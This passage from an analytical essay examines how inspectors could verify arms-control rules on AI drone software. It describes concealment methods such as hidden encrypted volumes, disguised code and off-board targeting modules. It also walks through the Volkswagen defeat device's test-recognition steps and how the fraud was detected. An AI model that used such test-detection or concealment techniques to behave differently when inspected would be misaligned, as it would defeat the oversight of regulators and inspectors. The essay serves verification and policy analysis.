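A reserve version costs almost nothing to store, but keeping it usable takes work. If the company updates its software 26 times a year, somebody has to make each change in the military version too, or it may fail on drones with newer cameras and motors. The military version also needs flight tests. Tests with three drones on a closed range may escape notice, but the state would learn little from them about how a thousand would perform under jamming. Realistic trials need more people, airspace and radio traffic, which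 foreign intelligence services can observe.

### Keeping the military part elsewhere

The state could instead leave the drone unchanged and put the military software in the control station. The drone would send its camera images by radio to a computer at the station, which would pick out the truck and send back an ordinary command to open the hook. Inspectors could take the drone apart and find exactly what the company had declared.

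The weakness is the radio link between the detector and the hook. An enemy can jam it, or use it to locate the drone and the station. The state also has to keep inspectors out of the station, and refusing them entry may make them suspicious.

Reinhold and Reuter point out that cyber tools often have exchangeable modules, and cite the malware platform Flame as an example. An inspector might find such a platform without the module that does the damage. For a large AI model, the missing part could be an undeclared data centre, which would be expensive and would give off heat that outsiders can measure.

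### Hiding it in storage or in code

A state may want to install the military software from the start, so that a signal can activate it later. It then has to hide the software from inspectors. Storage is the easier place to do this, because a hidden volume of well-encrypted data looks just like free space filled with random numbers. If an inspector demands a password, the state can supply one that opens harmless files, and the inspector can't tell whether a second password exists.

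The inspector can have a hidden volume destroyed without finding it. The agreement could require the state to overwrite all free space with numbers the inspector supplies, as in the memory check described earlier. Overwriting only part of the space could miss a hidden file, because a 12-megabyte file takes up less than 0.04 percent of a 32-gigabyte card. Hidden storage is also unreliable, since ordinary software treats the space as free and may write over the secret files. Code on the drone also has to open the volume, so an inspector reading the approved code might find the part that does.

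Hiding a military function in the code itself takes the most skill, because the function has to look like something else, stay inactive in every test and still work when needed. Good programmers can do this, as DARPA's red teams showed when analysts missed more than a quarter of their subtler apps. But a hidden function is very incriminating if found. A state could plausibly blame a wrong setting on a mistake, or a bomb on an unmodified drone on a contractor, but not explain away a targeting function scattered through the code in 30 pieces. A careful state would therefore probably choose one of the easier disguises, which inspectors are also less likely to detect.

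### Volkswagen's emissions software

A well-documented case of software that behaved differently for its inspectors comes from the car industry. Regulators measure a new car's exhaust in a laboratory, where a driver follows a published pattern of speeds with the wheels turning on rollers. The American city test, for example, lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 17.8 kilometres. Publishing the pattern lets anyone repeat the test fairly, but also lets a programmer write software that recognises the test.

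Volkswagen had a reason to do so. According to a U.S. Department of Justice statement of facts, which the company accepted when it agreed to plead guilty, supervisors realised in about 2006 that they could not design a diesel engine that would both meet the new American limit on nitrogen oxides and attract enough buyers.

Contag, Li and colleagues, in *How They Did It*, worked out in 2017 how the software recognised a test. They used binaries from the engine computers and technical documents that car enthusiasts had traded online. In outline, it worked like this:

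1. When the engine started, the software checked the air pressure and the temperatures of the coolant, fuel and oil. If they were in the right ranges, it assumed that a test might be under way and kept the pollution controls working properly.
2. During the drive, it compared the distance covered with the time elapsed. For each known test, it had an upper and a lower limit for the distance at every moment.
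3. Once the car had strayed outside the limits for every test, the software switched to engine settings that allowed far more pollution.
4. Some later versions also checked whether the steering wheel had turned more than 20 degrees, because nobody needs to steer a car on rollers.

The laboratory missed this because it correctly measured emissions that were within the limit during the test. *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance* (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016) reports that two Volkswagens tested in the California regulator's laboratory emitted 0.022 and 0.016 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre, against a limit of 0.044.

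The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, hired Carder's team at West Virginia University to test diesel cars sold in America. ICCT hoped to show European legislators that low emissions were feasible, and the team was not looking for fraud. The team proposed a budget of about $194,000 and received about $69,000. It put portable measuring equipment in three cars and drove them on ordinary roads, one of them for nearly 4,000 kilometres, according to ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S*. West Virginia University's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) reports that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road and the other 5 to 20 times.

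These measurements showed that something was wrong but did not identify the cause. For over a year, Volkswagen employees gave regulators false technical explanations and offered repairs. The regulators kept asking and threatened not to certify the 2016 models. On 19 August 2015, an employee disobeyed instructions and told California officials that some cars treated their emissions differently on test rollers than on the road. The company admitted the cheating two weeks later.

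Once researchers knew the trick, they could search for it quickly. Contag and colleagues wrote a tool that searches a binary for pairs of limits that the program compares with the distance driven. They collected 963 versions of engine software from Volkswagen's repair website and from car-tuning enthusiasts. The tool analysed 924 of them, typically in under two minutes each, and flagged 406, or 44 percent, as containing a potential "defeat device", the legal term for such software. In 73 of the 406, the code was present but the comparison was not in use because the settings had disabled every test profile.

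The researchers found strong evidence that Bosch, which supplied the engine computers, had written the code and that car makers had switched it on by entering their own values. In its statement of facts, Volkswagen instead attributes the design to its own employees and an engineering company in Berlin. It is not entirely clear who designed what, even with the binaries, the documents and a confession.

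The tool also could not detect a different defeat device that Contag and colleagues found in a Fiat model. Their tool searched for distance limits, but this device used a timer to keep emissions low for about as long as a test lasts.

### From a car maker to a state

Arms inspectors could copy the road testers and use their own instruments to measure what a machine does in conditions the inspected state can't predict. Carder and colleagues suggest surprise test patterns, or patterns that regulators change regularly. ICCT's *Catching defeat devices* offers a seven-step method that looks for suspicious changes in a car's behaviour, because the code is so hard for outsiders to evaluate. Testing a drone on a simulator is much like testing a car on rollers, so inspectors should also test the drone outdoors, on routes the state has not seen.

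A hidden military function can be harder to detect than Volkswagen's emissions cheating. The cars polluted too much in everyday driving, and anyone with the equipment could measure one of the roughly 590,000 in the United States on a public road. A drone with a hidden attack mode can deliver parcels normally until a war begins, and watching those deliveries would not reveal the mode. The road testers could also compare their readings with a legal limit in grams, but there is no such numerical limit for military purpose. Contag and colleagues could download much of the software from a repair website, and an army is unlikely to make its software available that way.

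Regulators had more power over Volkswagen than inspectors would have over a state. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* lists a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion and civil penalties of $1.5 billion, on top of earlier settlements of $14.7 billion and $1 billion. The $20 billion total is about $34,000 per car. The company also had to accept an independent monitor and test its cars with the same type of portable equipment that had exposed its cheating. Penalties in older emissions cases were much smaller. Volkswagen paid $120,000 in 1974 to settle a case about defeat devices, and General Motors later paid $11 million over Cadillacs that polluted more when the air conditioning was on. A state that refuses to pay or admit a monitor faces at most the sanctions that other states are willing to impose.

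After the Volkswagen scandal, the British, German and French governments tested almost 150 diesel models on the road. According to the University of Michigan, about 90 percent exceeded the limit they had met in the laboratory, and average emissions were more than six times the standard. The other car makers faced much less outrage, partly because they had not concealed their devices and claimed that a legal exemption covered them. A state could likewise openly declare a delivery drone's ability to find vehicles and say that it keeps parcels from landing on parked cars.

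### Whether AI tools help the hider or the finder

Published results from 2025 and 2026 do not settle whether AI coding tools help inspectors more than programmers trying to hide code. The tests by Grabowski and colleagues and by Microsoft measured how well AI agents find malicious code, but not how much the same tools would help a programmer hide such code.

Inspectors can keep the binaries from every visit and check them again with each new AI model, which should give them a growing advantage in detection. A hidden function would have to escape tools that did not exist when it was written. But a state could also use AI tools for routine work, such as carrying 26 updates a year over to its secret military version, so fewer programmers would need to know the secret. If the military version is not on the drone during the inspection, better code-reading tools will not find it.

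### What it costs to keep the secret

Disguising military software can be harder than the ease of copying, changing or deleting it suggests, because a concealed programme has to survive testing, staff turnover, defectors and foreign intelligence services. Its chance of staying secret depends heavily on how many people know about it. Suppose that each person who knows the secret has a 1 percent chance of exposing it in any year, independently of the others. A secret shared by 40 people would then have about a 3 percent chance of lasting nine years, compared with about 64 percent for one shared by five.

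Volkswagen kept its secret for about nine years, although engineers objected as early as 2006. A supervisor told them, in substance, not to get caught. In 2012 parts began to fail in customers' cars. Engineers suspected that the software was keeping cars in test mode too long on the road, which strained the exhaust system. Two supervisors told them to destroy the document they had used to explain this. The company then added the steering-wheel check to make the software better at detecting tests, installed it in existing cars during maintenance, and told regulators and customers that the update was an improvement.

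Some employees had again raised concerns about the steering-wheel check with their superiors, but nobody told American regulators until the road measurements had put the company under pressure. Staff turnover and bad consciences were therefore weaker safeguards than one might hope. The attempt to keep the secret did produce more evidence. About 40 employees deleted thousands of documents in 2015, and the company later recovered many of them.

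A state can screen its staff and imprison those who talk, but foreign intelligence services also try to recruit its staff. The Soviet Union hid a biological weapons programme inside supposedly civilian institutes for about fifteen years, until Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of them, defected to Britain in 1989. That programme employed many thousands of people and needed laboratories and production plants, whereas five engineers with a desktop computer could prepare new weights for the delivery drone.

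The argument from cost is therefore convincing for hidden code in a large fleet, or for a military version that needs realistic trials. It is weak for a replacement data file and does not apply to unmodified civilian software. Intelligence services investigating the delivery drone would probably learn more from finding a test range with old tanks on it than from examining the drone's memory.

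## Weighing the evidence and writing rules that can be checked

Old tanks on a test range, an unexplained line of code and a missing radio receiver could each have an innocent explanation. An inspector has to judge such clues together, and the conclusion depends partly on how rare military programs are among those inspected, which no instrument measures.

### How much an alarm is worth

Suppose a state declares that 1,000 drone programs are civilian, but ten are military. The inspector has a code-reading tool that flags 90 percent of military programs but also wrongly flags 5 percent of civilian ones. These figures are illustrative, and the assumed accuracy may be too high. In DARPA's trials, Iowa State University's analysts missed 28 percent of the subtler malicious apps.

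The tool flags nine of the ten military programs and about 50 of the 990 civilian ones (5 percent). Only nine of the roughly 59 flags, or about 15 percent, are correct. A minister who hears that the tool catches 90 percent of military programs might wrongly treat a flag as near-proof of cheating.

The inspector then adds a flight test with the same error rates. If the two checks' errors are independent, the inspector can combine them in two ways.

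| Programs the inspector treats as suspect | Military programs flagged | Civilian programs flagged | Share of flags that are right | Military programs missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the code tool alone | 9 | about 50 | 15% | 1 |
| Flagged by both checks | about 8 | 2 or 3 | 77% | about 2 |
| Flagged by either check | nearly 10 | about 97 | 9% | 0.1 on average |

Requiring both flags makes an accusation far more reliable, but it misses about two military programs instead of one. It also requires less testing, because the inspector has to fly only the 59 drones that the code tool flagged. Acting on either flag misses almost no military programs but wrongly flags nearly a hundred others. Nitze's standard helps in choosing between these rules. Missing a program that schedules an army's repairs hardly matters, but a missed targeting program could be on every drone the next day.

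Working in odds gives the same answers with less arithmetic. Before any check, the odds that a program is military are 10 to 990, or 1 to 99. A military program is 18 times as likely to be flagged as a civilian one (90 percent divided by 5 percent), so each independent flag multiplies the odds by 18. One flag raises the odds to 18 to 99, and a second raises them to 324 to 99, a probability of about 77 percent.

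The starting odds matter just as much. If 100 of the 1,000 programs were military, a single flag would already be right two times out of three. Evidence from outside the software, such as a defector's testimony or a satellite picture of that test range, is valuable because it raises the odds before anyone reads the code.

### Checks that share a weakness

The multiplication is valid only if the checks are independent. A military program that the code tool misses must be no more likely than other military programs to pass the flight test, and a civilian program that one check wrongly flags must be no more likely than other civilian programs to be wrongly flagged by the other check.

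A good disguise breaks the first condition. Suppose the one military program that the code tool misses is a civilian-looking version that the state will replace after the visit. The flight test will miss it too, because the drone will behave like a parcel drone that day. If the checks are independent, a program that passes both has about a 1 in 9,000 chance of being military. If the same disguise defeats both, the chance is about 1 in 900, slightly higher than the 1 in 940 after the code check alone. The second clean result then gives the inspector no extra reassurance, because the flight test has only removed some innocent programs from the group that passed and left the military one in it.

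False alarms can also share a cause. An inspector might find pictures of tanks in the training data of a crop-survey detector, then show the detector new pictures of tanks and find that it recognises them. If the developers started from a public model trained on ImageNet, which includes tanks, both results have the same innocent explanation and are not independent pieces of evidence. If the two checks always flagged the same programs, the second flag would add no information, and the share of flagged programs that were correctly flagged would stay at 15 percent.

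The example also assumes that errors are accidental, but an inspected state can choose its disguise. A tool that catches 90 percent of military programs on average may catch none of those that keep their targeting software in the control station. Before adding another check, an inspector should ask which disguise would defeat both it and the existing ones. Reading the code, hashing the weights and running the drone on a simulator all examine the same machine on the same day, so one disguise might defeat all three. The state would have to falsify network records or contracts for aerial photographs separately, because they come from other sources.

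Statistics cannot determine how much doubt is tolerable. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests, but seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Khrushchev had proposed three on-site inspections a year, and Washington wanted seven. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that no technical expert had derived either number. Each was a political judgment about how much uncertainty to accept. The talks did not produce a complete ban, and the treaty the two countries signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed intrusive inspection.

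In the example, suppose an agreement allows a few thorough follow-up inspections, each certain to reveal what a program is for, and the inspector chooses at random among the 59 flagged programs. With three inspections, the inspector has a 60 percent chance of finding no military program. With seven, the chance falls to 29 percent.

### Rules and what they require the inspector to prove

Drafters can make the inspector's work much easier by changing what a rule prohibits. The table applies five kinds of rule to the delivery drone.

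| What the rule limits | Example | What the inspector has to prove | Result for the delivery drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | No software made for attacks | What developers or operators intend | The software alone gives no answer |
| Capability | No drone that finds an object and releases a load unaided | That the drone can do this | It breaks the rule, as do similar delivery drones |
| Observable feature | No small drone with a device that can drop a load in flight | That the device is there | It fails with the hook and passes with the winch and latch |
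| Quantity of computing | No undeclared training run above a threshold | How much computing the chips have done | The rule does not apply, because the detector is too small |
| Human control of each attack | A person must order every attack | That a person gave the order | The rule does not apply until somebody attacks with it |

A rule about purpose comes closest to what most people want, but code does not contain its purpose. Such a rule can still work. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers prohibits laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness and sets no limit on a laser's power. Lamberth and Scharre count it as a success so far, but it has no inspectors, and armies may not want the weapon very much. Lamberth and Scharre find that arms control succeeds most often with weapons that are not especially valuable, which suggests it is less likely to succeed with drones.

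It is easier to show that software has a capability than to rule one out, as with the test pictures of tanks. A narrower rule about which commands can reach the weapon avoids much of this difficulty, provided states build their weapons with verification zones.

A rule based on observable features gives the inspector the firmest evidence, but it also covers machines that raise no concern. This breadth has an advantage, since Lamberth and Scharre find that states at war have generally respected complete bans better than rules that permit a weapon in some circumstances, partly because enemies can more easily tell what counts as restraint.

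A rule can fail if it names the wrong feature. Before the First World War, states had outlawed poison gas, but only when it was delivered by projectiles. At the Second Battle of Ypres, Germany released chlorine from canisters, which the rule technically allowed. Similarly, if drafters banned armed drones under 25 kilograms, some manufacturer would soon avoid the ban by offering one that weighed 26.

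States could also regulate behaviour that others can see. Lamberth and Scharre's example is a rule for how autonomous naval vessels should act near other ships, whatever algorithm steers them. Another navy can check compliance by watching from its own ships, without access to the code. However, a software update could change the behaviour overnight, so seeing a vessel follow the rule gives little assurance that it will keep doing so.

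Limits on computing depend on a physical object, the AI chip. Lamberth and Scharre see them as attractive because they would work even if some chips were smuggled. Training one of the largest models takes thousands of chips, so a few smuggled boxes would not help a state much. The limits apply mainly to training, since running a finished model takes far less computing, and finished models spread. According to Lamberth and Scharre, open equivalents of two early OpenAI models, GPT-3 and DALL·E, appeared after 14 and 15 months, and somebody leaked Meta's LLaMA model onto a public message board despite the company's attempts to restrict it. A computing threshold also measures a model's size, not its military purpose, so it could cover a very large chatbot and miss a very small model that guides a bomb.

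If a rule requires a person to control each attack, inspectors don't need to establish the software's purpose. They only have to match a sample of attacks to recorded orders, as in Gubrud and Altmann's scheme. However, this check detects a violation only after someone has been hit.

Lamberth and Scharre list intrusive inspection as a further option, though it is really a way of collecting evidence, and rules about purpose or capability need it most. They expect it to remain a "weak option" unless states can deal with fast software updates after the inspectors leave. Devices that monitor the software continuously might help, but Lamberth and Scharre warn that if an army makes a permitted update just before a conflict, the alarm could convince other states that it is cheating. A crisis makes this worse because states already think cheating is more likely and will read a false alarm as a true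 one.

Drafters also have to decide who bears the burden of proof when a program is flagged. If the inspector must prove that a program is military, most of the 59 cases in the example will end without a finding. If the state must show that each flagged program is civilian, the developers of about 50 civilian programs will have to produce evidence. That burden is tolerable when the agreement lists in advance what evidence will suffice, such as a reproducible build, design documents from the time, or a second flight test on a route the inspector chooses. Without such a list, the inspector could reject whatever evidence the state offers, and the state could complain of harassment.

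### Whether such agreements are worth making

The US National Security Commission on AI, which Congress set up and which published its final report in 2021, judged arms control for AI weapons "currently technically unverifiable". This still seems roughly right for rules about the purpose of software and for most weapons already in service, but it is too sweeping for rules about hooks, chips or recorded orders. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative is more optimistic than the commission about data centres, but only slightly more optimistic about weapons.

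Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, oppose any agreement. They believe that China wants one in order to cheat, and that the United States would lose its lead because American courts and agencies would hold American companies to the rules while the Communist Party made sure that Chinese companies ignored them. They add that treating AI as a class of weapons is a category error, because the same model can write a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon "with no inspectable change in inventory". They say that the AI model Claude wrote most of the section containing that passage, using ideas from one author's conversation with it.

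That objection is sound against a rule about what a general-purpose model is for. Dodge and Hochberg extend it to computing, model weights, engineering talent and electricity supply. They think inspectors could not check or cap any of these. They have a point about talent and weights, but inspectors can meter the electricity supplied to a building and count the processors inside.

Their alternative also relies on tracking chips. They want the United States to use strict export controls to deny China and its partners advanced hardware, cloud access and expertise. As evidence of gaps in the present controls, they cite three men whom Singapore charged with fraud over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and a Reuters review that found at least eleven Chinese organisations seeking restricted chips through cloud services. If officials cannot track chips well enough to verify a treaty, they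 will struggle to enforce an embargo, which has to work without the buyer's cooperation. The embargo would also be temporary, because Western control of the key inputs will last only five to ten years, according to estimates that Dodge and Hochberg cite.

Their historical argument is harder to answer. Other governments knew that Germany was violating the Versailles Treaty and did nothing effective about it. Better detection would not have helped, because they lacked the will to respond. An agreement on military software could fail in the same way if inspectors gave excellent evidence to governments that did not want to act on it.

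Lamberth and Scharre emphasize reciprocity. They cite the political scientist James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, in which violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other. States that respect a limit usually do so because they fear the same treatment in return, and a treaty's legal status seems to make little difference. The bans on landmines and cluster munitions have no formal inspections, although they require states to be open about destroying their stocks.

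Mistakes do more damage when each side's restraint depends on the other's. Germany and Britain entered the Second World War hoping to avoid bombing each other's cities. In August 1940 German bombers strayed off course and hit central London, Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and the restraint collapsed. A false accusation about software could end an agreement in much the same way, which is a reason to wait for a second, independent flag before accusing anyone publicly.

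Daley is more hopeful than Dodge and Hochberg, but only under certain conditions. His test case is an agreement between the United States and China to declare in advance, and allow monitoring of, any AI training run above a set amount of computing. Both sides could keep training, and each would gain warning of what the other was doing. Daley thinks both might want that if neither expects a small lead to become permanent. If a large lead in AI could bring a lasting, decisive advantage, the leader would have no reason to take part. An agreement between only these two countries would also not be enough, since others host chips and cloud services.

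Daley mainly argues that improving one part of AI verification can worsen another. Better analysis of a data centre's records would detect more violations but also let inspectors infer more of the secrets in those records. The inspected state would then try to reveal less. Domestic opponents of the agreement could use the resulting uncertainty to demand still more intrusive checks. The second check in the example involves the same trade-off, since it raises the chance that a flag is correct from 15 to 77 percent but also shows foreign inspectors how the drone flies.

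The Uppsala University research linked durable inspection systems to high stakes and a lack of other ways to detect cheating. By that test, secret training of the most powerful models is a better candidate for an agreement than drones. A few hidden parcel drones with bombs would not decide a war. Switching thousands of drones to autonomous attack on the same day would be more serious, and examining wreckage would give no warning of it.

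### Where the negotiations stand

States discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 parties and decides by consensus. Its Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, as Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports. An expert group will instead work on a text in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether it should be binding. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons.

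Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes a proposal on the screen at about two in the morning to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the verb "negotiate" and to the prohibitions. By half past three both were gone, and states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The experts' previous mandate, reproduced in a United Nations document (2025), was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument". After three years of work, the group has therefore moved from drafting elements to drafting a whole text of uncertain status.

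The adopted phrase does not mention checking whether other states comply. The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, did not mention it either when he presented the results of those three years in September. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of that meeting, he listed a description of the weapons, the application of the laws of war, human judgement and control, ways to reduce risk, and responsibility and accountability. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that these elements create no new legal obligations, according to another United Nations transcript.

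A treaty's description of the weapons would greatly affect what an inspector has to prove. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the expert group, characterises a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. If a treaty kept the word "can", a remotely piloted drone with an unused autonomous setting would qualify, and an inspector would have to prove that the setting was absent, which Gubrud and Altmann considered virtually impossible. The requirement of human control would be easier to check, because control of an attack can leave a record. But Russia told the September meeting that each state should choose its own forms and methods of control. If states did so, an inspector would have no common standard to compare the record with.

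China told the same meeting that it supports developing rules within the convention and wants a mandate acceptable to everyone. It also made a narrower commitment with the United States in November 2024. According to the White House, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they announced no way of checking this. Lamberth and Scharre give restrictions on AI in nuclear command as their example of a rule that an adversary probably couldn't see being broken.
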